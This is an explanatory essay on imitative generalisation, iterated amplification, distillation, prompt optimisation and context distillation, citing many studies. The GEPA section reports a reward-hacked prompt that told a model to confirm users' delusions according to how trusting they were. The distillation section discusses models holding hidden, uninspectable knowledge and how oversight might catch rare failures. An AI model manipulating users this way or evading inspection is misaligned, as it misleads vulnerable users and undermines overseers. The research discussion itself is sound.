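Prior(Z) is the probability people assign to Z being true before seeing D. The model f is trained to imitate people, and f(y | x, Z) estimates the probability that a person who accepts Z would assign to answer y for question x. The logarithms turn a product of probabilities into a sum. Each logarithm is zero or negative, and closer to zero is better.

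*Notes on Learning the Prior* explains where the formula comes from. If the examples are independent once Z is given, the Z with the highest total is the one a person would find most probable after reading all of D and updating on it correctly. Nobody has to read all of D, because each person judges one question with the help of Z and software adds up the results. The catch-up time C is then the time it takes to read a few pages, no matter how large D is.

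In *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*, Barnes describes training in which people compare two documents, or two answers, and say which is more plausible, since they can't be expected to state exact probabilities. Models learn to predict these judgments, so the search can score far more documents than people could read. As the search reaches unfamiliar documents, people judge some of those too, and the models learn from the new judgments. Finally, people use the winning document to answer a sample of D*, and another model learns to imitate them on the rest.

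A model that imitates people well on average can still fail in rare cases. One reader pointed out that it might give a catastrophic answer so rarely that it would probably never do so during training. Christiano agreed and said this problem needed a separate remedy.

### Two descriptions of a husky

Barnes's example is a set of labeled dog photos, D, in which all the huskies happen to be standing on snow. In D*, some are on grass. The labelers know what dogs are but not the breeds. One candidate for Z is the note that a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf. Another is the note that a photo shows a husky if the bottom half is mostly white. Both work on D, but the second fails on huskies standing on grass.

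Suppose D has 1,000 photos, and people with either document assign a probability of 0.9 to each photo's correct label. Before seeing D, they think the first document has a 1 in 100 chance of being right and the second has a 1 in 100,000 chance.

| | Fluffy, wolf-like dog | White bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| log Prior(Z) | −4.6 | −11.5 |
| Sum of log f over 1,000 photos | −105.4 | −105.4 |
| Total | −110.0 | −116.9 |

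The first document wins because of the prior alone. People then use it on D* and recognize huskies on grass.

The result depends on the two documents fitting about equally well. White ground is easier to spot than a resemblance to a wolf, so people who use the snow rule might well be more confident. If they give the correct label a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the snow rule gains about 0.095 per photo. It overtakes the other document after 73 photos, and after 1,000 its total is −21.6. With billions of examples, even a tiny advantage in fit would outweigh any reasonable prior.

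More varied data would help. If D included one husky on grass, and people using the snow rule gave "husky" a probability of 0.01, that photo would cancel the advantage the rule gains from about 47 others. A fuller description of huskies would also help, because people using it would be more confident. So the human prior protects mainly against bad explanations that fit the data no better than a good one, and the search still has to find the good one.

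Barnes admits that nobody needs this method to classify dogs, since people could use a breed guide or look through D and make their own notes. It would be useful where the patterns are too complicated to infer from a few examples.

### A library that workers consult in parts

A few pages can't hold everything a specialist knows, so Christiano would let Z grow into something like a library of facts and rules of thumb. Workers in a decomposition tree would look up the parts they need to answer a question. Alternatively, two AI systems could debate what to predict if everything in Z were true, quoting short passages to a human judge. *Notes on Learning the Prior* compares this to spending a few hours on Wikipedia before answering each question. Someone labeling a photo of a dog would need only the descriptions of similar-looking dogs.

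Barnes told a reader that letting the workers search D itself would take a ridiculous amount of computation, because a debate might have to include branches as large as the whole dataset wherever an answer depended on patterns in it. Z contains the lessons already extracted from D.

A worker who opens the library's entry on Hessian-free optimization has only a few minutes to understand it, just as with a glossary written by hand. But a passage improves the predictions only if the workers who read it predict better, so under this objective even a brilliant explanation would be worth nothing if nobody could follow it in time. An expert who writes notes by hand gets no such measurement and may misjudge how much newcomers can follow.

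### Harder than ordinary training, and perhaps less accurate

Christiano warned that finding Z might be much harder than training a network on D directly. Text has no gradient, so a search over texts has to try changes and score the results. Christiano suggested having people propose documents or revisions and training a model to imitate their proposals. The model f also has more to learn than an ordinary network, because it must predict how people's answers would change as Z changes.

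Christiano conceded that even a successful search wouldn't produce forecasts as good as those of a person who had spent years practising on D. Practised judgment is hard to write down, and Barnes notes that people probably learn to recognize dog breeds more easily from examples than from descriptions. She also imagines a blind person labeling photos using a written Z. The text would be extremely long, because it would have to explain how to go through the image pixel by pixel and calculate where the edges are. Christiano's critics had raised a similar problem about translating French.

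Barnes suggests instead making Z a neural network with written labels on its parts. For example, neuron 327 might be labelled as a detector of dog ears. A blind person could then use the parts that detect ears, tails and fur without knowing how they work. False labels are a danger, since a network with a snow detector labelled as a husky detector would still fit D well. Barnes hopes that people would give such a network a low prior if they saw that snow without ears or fur could set off the husky detector.

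Christiano first pictured Z as a text much larger than the network, which another model could supply piece by piece. About a year later, he expected Z would have to be roughly the size of the network's weights and reflect their structure. Geoffrey Irving, who wrote a follow-up in 2022 with Rohin Shah and Evan Hubinger, also thought Z would probably end up as weights. *Notes on Learning the Prior* suggests that the proposal might then turn into Chris Olah's Microscope AI, in which people train a network normally, study what it has learned, and use that knowledge themselves.

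### Judging a thousand claims at once

Workers can use a large Z in small pieces, but Prior(Z) is a judgment about the whole. Taken literally, it is the probability that every statement in Z is true. If Z has 1,000 independent statements and each is 99 percent likely, the probability that they are all true is about 1 in 23,000. A contradiction anywhere in Z makes it zero. In practice, statements depend on one another, which can raise the probability a great deal, but nobody can hold enough of a large Z in mind to work out how much.

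Irving considered whether people could judge small groups of statements and combine the results. *Notes on Learning the Prior* uses a four-sided die to show how this can go wrong. One document contains the claims that a roll will be "1 or 2", "1 or 3" and "1 or 4". Any two of these are both true only if the roll is 1, which has probability 1/4, and then the third is true as well. A second document replaces the last claim with "2 or 3". Any two claims are still both true with probability 1/4, but all three can never be true together. Someone who checked only pairs couldn't tell the two documents apart, and a dishonest debater could exploit that.

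Sorting the statements by topic doesn't solve the problem either. Irving imagines a language model that changes a sentence about huskies in small steps until it is about ripe tomatoes. Each sentence makes nearly the same claim as the one before, yet the first and last are unrelated, so there is no clear place to divide them into independent groups.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* leaves open whether it is time to give up on the idea. Irving replied that he didn't see how a model could explain statistical knowledge to people without some simplifying assumption. Safety would then require either that the resulting errors fit within the safety margin or that the model act only on knowledge people can interpret. The second option depends on a reliable way to get a model to reveal what it knows, which is an unsolved problem. Barnes said in a podcast interview that she and Christiano had nothing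 in mind that "actually seems like it would work", though she thought the general direction was right.

### Improving instructions by trial and error

The closest experiments so far improve the written instructions, or prompt, that a language model receives. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) starts with a simple prompt and runs the model on a few tasks. A second model reads the attempts, the scores and any comments, such as compiler error messages, and rewrites the prompt. If the new prompt scores better on those tasks, GEPA tests it on a larger set. It then picks the next prompt to revise from those that did best on at least one task, so that it doesn't get stuck improving a single idea. Finally, it returns the prompt with the highest average score.

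Agrawal and colleagues compared this with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model's weights to make successful attempts more likely. Across six sets of tasks, the small model Qwen3 8B averaged 45.2 percent at first, 48.9 after reinforcement learning and 54.9 with GEPA's prompts. GEPA used an average of about 3,900 attempts per set, and reinforcement learning used 24,000. Reinforcement learning did better only on competition mathematics, where it scored 38 percent to GEPA's 32. GEPA's prompts for Qwen3 8B also raised the average score of another model, GPT-4.1 mini, by nine points, so text developed for one worker can help another.

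The result most relevant to expertise involves writing programs for a recently introduced AMD chip. GPT-4o's programs used an average of 4.25 percent of the chip's vector-processing capacity, with up to ten attempts at each. Access to technical manuals raised the average to 16.33 percent. With a single prompt from GEPA and no manuals at the time of use, it was 26.85 percent, though GEPA's search for that prompt could consult relevant manual sections in response to errors. This is roughly what Z is supposed to do, but Agrawal and colleagues scored the prompt on the same tasks GEPA used to develop it, and they call the results preliminary.

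Other gains have little to do with expertise. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026), GEPA raised a DeepSeek model's score on a set of maths problems from 85.2 to 90.8 percent. Much of the improvement came from rules about answer format, such as giving exact values instead of decimals, which made nearly correct answers match the expected ones.

Sometimes the search finds no improvement. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (2026) used GEPA to try to make Qwen3 8B endorse people's actions about as often as human respondents do. After about 8,000 evaluations, GEPA had not found a prompt better than the original. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that such comparisons mix up whether any prompt could produce the behavior with whether the search is good enough to find one. A failed search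 therefore doesn't show whether a suitable prompt exists.

Newer methods try to improve the search or reduce the computation it needs. *PrefPO* (2026) averaged 0.875 on nine tasks, slightly above GEPA's 0.870. *Prompt-MII* (Xiao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to read examples of a task and write the instructions in one go, instead of making 100 to 1,000 model calls for each new task. *RLPE* (2026) also trains a model to write prompts, using reinforcement learning. This resembles Christiano's suggestion of training a model to propose candidates for Z, except that his model would learn from people's proposals.

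GEPA has no equivalent of Prior(Z). It chooses prompts by their scores alone, so it would accept the snow rule if it scored well. *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) gives an example of what can result. One test deliberately rewarded a model for agreeing with the mistaken beliefs of users who trusted AI uncritically. GEPA produced a prompt that told the model to sort users into skeptics and believers, debunk the suspicions of the skeptics and confirm those of the believers.

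Biddulph and Carroll could read the strategy in the prompt, and they used a language model to delete the objectionable instructions. This generally lowered the flawed reward but improved performance on what they wanted, a little like applying a human prior after the search has finished. Deleting instructions doesn't always work, because ones that look harmless can have unexpected effects. When the prompt still told the model to use words like "quantum" and "surveillance", the model tended to keep confirming users' delusions. The prompts also earned less reward than reinforcement learning in two of the three tests, perhaps because some strategies are hard to put into words.

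A reader who commented on *Prompt optimization makes misalignment legible* saw big similarities to imitative generalization but knew of no experiments on it. The prompts in these studies guide language models, whereas Z has to guide people, or models trained to imitate people's judgments. GEPA also needed only 79 to 737 attempts on its training tasks to find its best prompts. A patient person could read that many, so we can't infer much from its success about optimising against a D with billions of examples.

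## Can the learning be trained into the workers instead?

Every worker who uses a background document has to read it, however good it is. Training the workers avoids this, because a model trained on a subject can answer questions about it without opening notes, just as someone who has worked through half a textbook doesn't go back to chapter one for each new problem. Christiano's scheme has included this kind of training, called distillation, from the start.

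### Three workspaces at a time

Suppose each worker can ask two sub-questions. In the first round, one person takes a question and two others answer the sub-questions, which makes a tree of three people. The tree answers a few thousand questions this way, and a model learns to give the same answers by itself. In the second round, a person again asks two sub-questions, but two copies of the model answer them. Each copy replaces a tree of three, so the final answer should be about as good as one from a tree of seven people. A second model learns from these answers, and its copies become the workers in the third round.

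| Round | Workspaces used per question | Workspaces in the tree it replaces |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 5 | 3 | 63 |
| 10 | 3 | 2,047 |
| 20 | 3 | 2,097,151 |

If every round needs 10,000 training questions, the 20 rounds use 600,000 workspaces in total, less than a third of what the full tree needs for one question. After that, the last model can answer a question in a single call. People would still have to handle 220,000 of those workspaces, so Christiano and colleagues train a second model to predict how a person would split questions and combine the answers.

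This is why Christiano didn't worry about the waste in his trees. In the comments on *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal*, he wrote that the hypothetical tree "is not intended to be competitive". Only a small, fixed number of its workspaces exist at any time, and the trained model replaces the rest. If a way of splitting questions needs a tree 1,000 times as large, the tree has about ten more levels, which means about ten more rounds of training. He expected the speed of the process to depend mainly on how fast the underlying model could learn.

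The argument assumes that each model is a good copy of the tree it learned from, but small errors can add up quickly. If people make a mistake in 1 percent of workspaces, the models imitate them perfectly, and one mistake anywhere spoils the final answer, then only about 53 percent of answers are right after five rounds. To do better, people have to notice bad sub-answers, or the models have to learn the general pattern and ignore occasional mistakes in their training data. Stuhlmüller said in his talk for Ought that distillation in rich domains would need much better machine learning than existed in May 2018, and that some domains would almost certainly resist distillation even with those improvements.

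If distillation works, it gives later workers something like the experience of having done the exercises. A model trained on thousands of answers to problems from chapter one can help a worker struggling with chapter two. But the person at the top of the tree learns nothing between rounds. In round 20 she still has 15 minutes, and she has to ask useful questions about material she has never studied. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a sophisticated enough model could also find useful sub-questions for her. That would help, but much of the judgment about how to approach the problem would then be inside the model, where she can't see it.

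### The experiments of 2018

Christiano and colleagues tried the loop on tasks whose correct answers a computer could calculate. In one, a rule moves each of 64 items to a new place, and the model has to find an item's place after up to 63 moves. The splitting algorithm generates two questions in turn. The first is where the item is after half the moves, and the second is where an item starting from that place would be after the other half. If the number of moves is odd, the algorithm also looks up one extra move.

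At first the model answered at random. The algorithm could work out two or three moves without the model, which then learned those answers. The algorithm could then use the model to work out four to seven moves, the model learned those too, and so on. The other tasks were to evaluate a variable defined in terms of other variables, find the shortest distance between two points in a network, identify the label on a group of connected points, and sum a function's values over all inputs that fit a pattern.

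The loop was almost as quick as ordinary training on the correct answers, but it used about twice as much computation per question because it generated its own training answers. The model was always slightly less accurate than the small tree it imitated, and on each new level of questions the tree was slightly less accurate than the model had been on the level below.

Training was about ten times faster because the model processed each network or list of moves once and reused the result for every question about it, including the sub-questions.

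These results are good evidence that a model can learn what a tree does when the tree already has a reliable method. They don't test whether the tree could learn a new concept. The model had to take in unfamiliar facts, because the networks and lists of moves were new, but the concepts stayed the same. The algorithm also had the right way to split every question from the start, such as halving the number of moves. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) says that these tasks have direct solutions "which we pretend we don't know", and describes iterated amplification as being in its very early stages. OpenAI planned to involve people later.

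### Workers who have already studied

Language models now start with far more knowledge than Christiano's models had. Before a model works in a tree, its developers pretrain it, which means training it to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Stuhlmüller mentioned pretraining only in passing, as a way to reduce the training data needed from people.

Pretraining answers much of the objection about expertise. Unlike Yudkowsky's agents with their single day of algebra, a model pretrained on mathematics textbooks and papers has in effect studied for years before its first 15 minutes begin, and so has every copy of it. The catch-up time C may therefore be close to zero for subjects that the published literature covers well. This fits METR's finding that AI models already had the general knowledge some contractors lacked.

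Martens published his work on Hessian-free optimization, so a model that can explain the method today may have learned it from the literature. Its ability to explain the method doesn't show that workers who had never heard of it could invent it.

The remaining gap is material that pretraining couldn't include because it was private, like a company's codebase, or too recent. The hardest case for a tree is a concept that its own workers have just invented. If one worker finds a useful new way to describe a problem, a worker launched an hour later starts without it, however broad its general knowledge.

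### Putting a book into a model

The simplest way to give a model new material is to include the text in its prompt. This works well but uses a lot of memory, because the model must store internal values for every word it has read. *Cartridges* (Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues, 2025) reports that a Llama model with 70 billion parameters needs 84 GB of memory to answer one question about a text of 128,000 tokens. Many books and codebases are also too long for a model to read at once.

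Training the model on the raw text works surprisingly badly. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages that it could easily understand when they were in view. Without the passages, it answered 32.7 percent of the questions correctly, and training on a passage raised that only to 33.5 percent. Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that a model trained on the raw text of a set of documents could recite them almost perfectly but answered other kinds of questions about them poorly.

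A model has to practise using the material, and it can write the exercises itself. In their main method, Eyuboglu and colleagues cut a text into pieces of 512 to 4,096 tokens. The model reads one piece, writes a question or request about it, and answers. The requests include summaries, practical uses and creative tasks. The system then trains a small set of stored values, called a cartridge, until the model with the cartridge predicts the same words as the model with the piece of text in view. The model's own weights don't change.

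This is context distillation, and it closely resembles one round of Christiano's loop. In both, a model working alone learns to imitate one that has help. The help comes from assistants answering sub-questions in Christiano's loop, and from a text in context distillation.

On average, cartridges matched the quality of answers with the full text in view while using 38.6 times less memory. The test most relevant to expertise was translating Kalamang, a language with little written material, into English. The textbook was 484,000 tokens long, nearly four times what the 8-billion-parameter model could take in at once. With a cartridge made from the whole book, the model translated much better than with the first 130,000 tokens in view, and about as well as with a 60,000-token version that people had edited down to the relevant parts. Christiano and Wei Dai had argued about whether short-lived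 workers could rebuild a translator's trained skill, and this is at least a small example of a model gaining some of that skill from a book too long for it to take in at once.

Making a cartridge of this quality took about 30 minutes on a machine with eight H100 processors. That is reasonable for a textbook that thousands of workers will use, but a codebase may change several times in that time.

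In *Doc-to-LoRA*, Charakorn, Cetin and colleagues (2026) reduced the time to less than a second. They trained a separate network on millions of texts to do the work of context distillation in one step. The network reads a document and produces a LoRA adapter, a small set of numbers that adjusts the main model's weights. The main model was small, with 2 billion parameters. On SQuAD, the reading-comprehension test that Zweiger and colleagues also used, the model with an adapter achieved 82.5 percent of the score it got with the text in its context. The next table gives results for longer documents, with questions that require combining several facts.

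| Method | Score relative to having the text in view | Time per document | Extra memory while storing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doc-to-LoRA, faster version | 86% | 0.2 seconds | 11.5 GB |
| Doc-to-LoRA, version that saves memory | 84% | 0.6 seconds | 3.8 GB |
| Context distillation, 25 practice questions | 75% | 465 seconds | 59.9 GB |
| Context distillation on the actual test question | 90% | 40 seconds | 7.8 GB |

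The last row is an upper limit, since nobody knows the real question in advance. Charakorn and colleagues expect that ordinary context distillation would overtake their method if it used hundreds or thousands of practice questions. They also suspect that their network learned to assume that every later question would be about the stored document. This could cause problems in a tree, where a worker carrying an adapter for one subject might get a sub-question about another.

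These methods are beginning to reach larger models and collections. *Cartridges at Scale* (2026) extends cartridges to large collections of documents. *Internalizer* (2026) describes a network that makes adapters for DeepSeek v4 Flash, which has 284 billion parameters. With an adapter for a document of up to 4,096 tokens, the model correctly predicted 84.9 percent of the document's tokens from the preceding ones, about 22 points more than without the adapter. But this measures recitation, and the raw-text cartridges showed that a model can recite a text without being able to use it.

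Most of the other tests require a model to find and combine facts from a text. They give little evidence of whether it could use a new concept to solve a hard problem. Context distillation is also limited because it trains the model to copy the answers it would give with the text, or part of it, in view. If the model can't understand an explanation of Hessian-free optimization while reading it, training on its own confused answers probably won't help much. So the method can save workers reading time, which is a large part of C for a codebase, but it helps less with material that is hard to understand even after reading it.

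### Better exercises, and forgetting

Zweiger and colleagues tried to improve the exercises. Their model reads a passage, writes some of its implications, and then trains on both. This raised its score when answering without the passage from 33.5 to 39.7 percent. Training on implications written by GPT-4.1, a much larger model, raised it to 46.3 percent. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the small model for writing implications that led to better answers after training, and it reached 47.0 percent.

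Each attempt at writing implications took 30 to 45 seconds to evaluate, because the system had to train a copy of the model and then test it. The system also needed questions with known answers for every passage. Someone writing about a well-understood subject can provide these, but a worker who has just invented a concept may not know how to test it well. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while the passage is still in its context, though they didn't try this.

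New learning can also damage old learning. The model scored 43.8 percent when it trained on 200 passages together, compared with 47.0 percent when it trained on one passage at a time. When it learned passages one after another, its performance on the earlier ones gradually declined, though it didn't collapse completely. A worker who forgets last month's conventions while learning this week's would be a poor substitute for someone with years on the project.

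Keeping the new knowledge in a separate cartridge reduces this problem. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared cartridges with LoRA adapters by testing each on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam unrelated to the stored text. The model's score fell from 54.7 to 45.3 percent as the adapters got larger, but only to 54.3 percent with cartridges. A user can also remove a cartridge to get the original model back, or load two at once. Cartridges made separately from two companies' annual reports could be used together, without further training, on questions that needed both reports.

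A tree could therefore keep one cartridge for each part of a codebase or branch of a literature, and a worker would load the two or three that seem relevant. Someone still has to know which cartridges are relevant, as with an index, and make new ones when the material changes.

### Knowledge that nobody can read

Training gives up much of the protection that short lifetimes were meant to provide against unwritten thoughts. A distilled model can contain the results of millions of workspaces in a form that nobody can inspect. A human worker also has knowledge that nobody can inspect, but under Ought's rules she can't add to it during the project and pass it on unseen.

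The trained model doesn't contain a record of the tree's written steps, because it copies only the tree's answers. Christiano and colleagues say the model may solve a problem in a totally different way, perhaps by treating it as a whole instead of splitting it as the tree would. They consider this flexibility important, since splitting an interesting problem can be very inefficient. Solving problems differently is also the most likely way for a model to acquire something like practised judgment, which the written steps left out.

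To reconstruct how the round-10 model might have reached a surprising answer, a person can put the same question to a small tree of round-9 models and read the sub-questions and sub-answers. This shows how the tree would reach the answer, but the round-10 model may have reached it differently, or may agree with the tree on this question and not on others.

Yudkowsky called his worry about this the X-and-only-X problem. It is easy to check that a program solves a Rubik's Cube, but much harder to check that it does nothing else, such as manipulating the computer's memory to send out cellphone signals. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid the problem, because it would do only what that person would do. But an imitation that merely looks right to human judges could have any property the judges can't detect.

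Christiano agreed that perfect imitation was implausible and proposed two other safeguards. One is informed oversight, in which a smarter system examines what a weaker one is doing and why. The smarter system would be the larger tree, made up of a person and several copies of an earlier model. It would have some access to the weaker model's internals, for example through a second model that shares that model's weights and generates explanations. The other safeguard is a set of techniques for preventing rare but serious failures. These include searching for situations where the model would behave badly, proving that it won't behave badly, and understanding its internals well enough to see why it won't.

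Both safeguards depend on the earlier rounds having gone well. If the round-3 model has a hidden flaw, copies with the same flaw help to oversee round 4. The oversight also has to be efficient, because Christiano thought even a tenfold slowdown would make the approach almost certain to lose out to less careful competitors. He called both safeguards hard problems and said he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed if either proved impossible. Rohin Shah was somewhat optimistic about informed oversight if researchers had strong tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network. He was much less optimistic if it would also require formal verification.

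The 2018 experiments tested neither safeguard. The model trained on the tree's answers with no overseer looking inside it, and the researchers could measure its accuracy because they already knew the correct answers.

Some work has examined what models hold after learning a particular text. *Learned Structure in Cartridges* (2025) examines the stored values in cartridges and how training changes them. This is a start, but it is far from being able to read a cartridge like a page of notes. *Doc2LoRA Provides Decodable Representations of Scientific Ideas* (2026) takes the more direct approach of loading an adapter made from a document into a model, then asking the model questions without giving it the document's text. The answers are in ordinary language, but their faithfulness depends on the network that made the adapter, and the published examples are single runs. The model could also hold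 something that none of the questions brings out.

A cartridge is easier to check than a model distilled from a huge tree, because the original text still exists. Someone can ask the same question with the cartridge and with the text in context, and compare the answers. Random checks like this would probably catch common mistakes but could easily miss rare ones. They could also miss losses in other subjects, just as testing the model only on the Kalamang book would not have revealed the fall in MMLU scores.

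Mistakes are also harder to correct once they have been trained into a model. Sumner stopped his agents' bad workarounds by adding one rule to the reviewers' instructions. If a trained model had picked up the same habit, he would have had to change its training data, retrain it, and test whether the habit was gone.

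## When is the cost of learning paid once, and when by every worker?

Writing a glossary takes a lot of work but is done once, while every worker has to spend a few minutes reading it. A simple model compares the two, using figures invented for illustration.

Suppose a long-lived expert studies a subject for C hours and then does N tasks that take w hours each, for a total of C + Nw hours. Short-lived workers can't study for C hours, so a tree of them first spends S hours producing shared material, such as a guide with an index. Each worker then spends r hours learning what they need from it and w hours on one task. The tree's total is S + N(r + w) hours, and it can do the work only if r + w fits within one worker's lifetime.

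Suppose C is 6 hours, S is 40 hours, r is 5 minutes, w is 8 minutes and the lifetime is 15 minutes. For 1,000 tasks, the expert needs 6 hours plus 8 minutes per task, or about 139 hours in total. The tree needs 40 hours plus 13 minutes per task, or about 257 hours, and each worker finishes two minutes before its lifetime ends.

| Tasks | Expert's hours | Tree's hours | Tree ÷ expert |
|---|---|---|---|
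| 10 | 7.3 | 42.2 | 5.8 |
| 100 | 19.3 | 61.7 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 139 | 257 | 1.84 |
| 10,000 | 1,339 | 2,207 | 1.65 |
| 100,000 | 13,339 | 21,707 | 1.63 |

Writing the guide adds four hours per task if the tree does ten tasks, but only 2.4 minutes per task if it does 1,000. Reading it adds five minutes per task however many there are. The ratio therefore falls towards 13/8, or 1.625, but never drops below it. After 480 tasks, the workers have spent longer reading the guide than its authors spent writing it. At 1,000 tasks, cutting one minute from the reading time saves nearly 17 hours.

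The guide is still well worth writing. Without it, 1,000 newcomers who each studied for six hours and then did one task would need 6,133 hours in total, and none of them could finish within a 15-minute lifetime.

Training the knowledge into the workers reduces r towards zero. If the same 40 hours of preparation produced good training exercises, the tree would need 173 hours for 1,000 tasks, plus the computation for training. It would need 34 hours more than the expert for any number of tasks, a difference that hardly matters over 100,000 tasks. Each worker would also have 15 minutes for the task instead of ten.

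The model's assumption that everyone takes eight minutes per task favours the tree. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* mentions an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times as fast as a generally skilled programmer. If the expert took four minutes per task, 1,000 tasks would take 73 hours, and the ratio would fall towards 3.25 instead of 1.625.

### Preparing before the questions arrive

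*Sleep-time Compute* (Lin, Snell and colleagues, 2025) measured savings of this kind with language models. A model usually gets the background and the question together and reasons about both while the user waits. In the paper's method, the model gets the background first, while it would otherwise be idle. It predicts what someone might ask, works out whatever seems useful, and rewrites the background to include the results. The rewritten text replaces the original for every later question.

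In one test problem, Alice and Bob take turns removing one or four tokens from a stack of n. Alice goes first, and whoever takes the last token wins. The model is later asked for how many values of n up to 2,024 Bob can be sure of winning. If it has already worked out that Bob wins whenever n leaves a remainder of 0 or 2 when divided by 5, it only has to count those numbers, and there are 809. It could use the same result to answer the question for any other limit.

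On school-level word problems, prepared models needed about a fifth as many tokens after receiving the question to reach the same accuracy. The saving was similar on competition mathematics, though one of the four models, o1, gained little. When models could use many tokens to answer the word problems, the unprepared ones did slightly better. Lin and colleagues suspect that the prepared text contained distracting material unrelated to the question.

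These savings don't include the cost of preparation. To account for it, Lin and colleagues generated about ten extra questions for each word problem. They counted a token spent while the user waits as ten times as expensive as a preparation token, because fast responses can cost roughly that much more. With ten questions per background text, the average cost of a question fell by up to a factor of 2.5, but preparation was less worthwhile with fewer questions.

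How soon preparation breaks even depends on the price of the tokens it uses. Suppose an ordinary answer takes 1,000 tokens, a prepared answer takes 200, and the preparation takes 8,000. The preparation breaks even after ten questions if all tokens cost the same, but after only one if preparation tokens cost a tenth as much. A company with idle computers overnight might reasonably use the lower price, but for human workers an hour of preparation costs as much as any other hour.

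Preparation also helped more when the question was easy to predict from the background. Lin and colleagues measured predictability by the probability another model assigned to each question. This is a drawback for research, where the important questions are often ones nobody expected when writing the notes.

The method was also tested on software changes that affected at least three files. An agent explored the repository and some related changes in advance. It was scored on whether it edited the same files as the original programmers, since there were no straightforward tests for whether its code worked. Preparation cut the tokens needed by up to about a third at low budgets, but at high budgets the unprepared agent did better. The prepared agent tended to edit more files, including some it should have left alone.

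This is decent evidence that one round of thinking can serve many later questions. It is weaker evidence for hard subjects, because the word problems gave only a few sentences of background and the model that prepared them could already understand them. Lin and colleagues leave for future work the case where the background changes between questions, as a codebase does.

### When the material changes

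If someone has to rebuild the guide after every M tasks, each rebuild takes S, so the tree needs an average of S/M + r + w per task. An expert who had to restudy the whole subject just as often would need C/M + w.

| Tasks before a full rebuild | Tree, minutes per task | Expert, minutes per task |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 15.4 | 8.4 |
| 100 | 37 | 11.6 |
| 10 | 253 | 44 |

If the guide lasts for six tasks or fewer, it saves no labor. Having each newcomer study the subject for six hours would take less labor, if they lived long enough.

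Textbook concepts are the best case for doing the work once and sharing it with every worker. The rules for derivatives have been the same for centuries, so a good explanation can serve an unlimited number of workers, and S per task becomes almost zero. Training the concept into the workers also makes sense, because it is stable and they won't need retraining. The difficulty is r. If no explanation of Hessian-free optimization fits into seven minutes, a worker with an eight-minute task can't use the guide, even if S is zero.

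A codebase that programmers edit every day seldom needs a completely new guide. Suppose the team does ten tasks a day, and each day's edits make 2 percent of the guide wrong. Rewriting that part takes 48 minutes a day, or 4.8 minutes per task, so 1,000 tasks take about 336 hours instead of 257. The extra time is acceptable, but only if someone can tell which 2 percent to rewrite. If nobody can, and the team rewrites the whole guide each day, the total rises to more than 4,200 hours. An expert who works on the code daily can more easily tell which parts are wrong, because she made some of the edits herself and probably heard about others.

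A growing literature causes a different problem by making the guide longer. Most new papers add to the guide without making the old pages wrong, so it rarely needs a complete rewrite. But if workers need an overview of the whole field and the reading time grows by 10 percent a year, r passes seven minutes in the fourth year, and from then on r + w no longer fits into 15 minutes. An editor can put this off by shortening the overview or by giving workers only the part about their own topic, but the shorter version may leave out a result from a distant part of the field that would have solved a worker's problem.

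### Who learns the subject first?

The model assumes that someone can write the guide. If it takes six hours to understand the subject and every worker stops after 15 minutes, no worker will ever understand it well enough to explain it. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky wasn't sure that any number of people with an IQ of 90, each living for one day, would ever invent fire or the wheel.

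One solution is to write the guide in 15-minute shifts. Forty hours of writing would take 160 shifts if nobody had to read the draft first. If each writer spends five minutes reading it, the guide takes 240 shifts, or 60 hours. If the reading takes ten minutes, the guide takes 480 shifts, or 120 hours. If the reading takes all 15 minutes, no writing gets done. Short shifts therefore suit a guide made of separate parts, such as descriptions of individual files, because a writer can add one part without reading the others.

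Short shifts let people inspect the whole process, but they rule out any thinking that takes longer than a shift. In his talk for Ought, Stuhlmüller mentioned people who give up on a puzzle, go to bed, and realize the answer in the shower the next day. He wanted to find out whether a tree of workers could solve such puzzles. Nobody can write down what happened overnight, so the next worker has nothing to continue from. In remarks published with the transcript, he also admitted to "a bit of a sleight of hand" in his examples, which showed people splitting up particular problems, such as a rough estimate. To get far beyond what the workers already know, people would in effect have to specify general methods for learning concepts and reasoning with them, which he thought was harder to get right.

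Another solution is to let a few specialists work for longer. In the example, one specialist could study for six hours and use the other 34 to write the guide. The specialist's work takes only 16 percent of the tree's 257 hours, but all 1,000 answers depend on it. Other workers can check individual statements in the guide, but they can't easily check the specialist's decisions about what to leave out, which depend on the kind of unwritten judgment that Ought's rule was supposed to exclude.

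The tree is also harder to justify if specialists are available. Twenty specialists could each study for six hours and then do 50 of the tasks, finishing in under 13 hours. This would take 253 hours of labor in total, slightly less than the tree uses. There would have to be some other reason to use short-lived workers. Perhaps specialists are scarce, the workers are copies of a model that are cheap to run, or someone wants to check every step.

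Yudkowsky thought that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano "could do nice things", but long-lived workers supply few training examples, which was one reason for the 15-minute limit. If only a few specialists are long-lived, the shortage of examples affects only their part of the work. A model could learn to use a guide from 1,000 short tasks, but it would learn very little about writing one from a single 40-hour example.

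The remaining solution is to train the workers in successive rounds. Suppose a textbook divides the six hours of study into 24 lessons of 15 minutes. Workers in the first round study lesson one, and training builds what they learned into the next round's workers, who can start on lesson two. By round 25, the workers have learned the whole course, although nobody has studied for more than 15 minutes. However, nobody can read what the workers have learned, and other workers can't use a new finding until the next round of training. The method also needs lessons ordered so that a worker can understand each one after learning only those before it. A textbook's author has already found such an order, but no such order exists yet for a concept that nobody has discovered.

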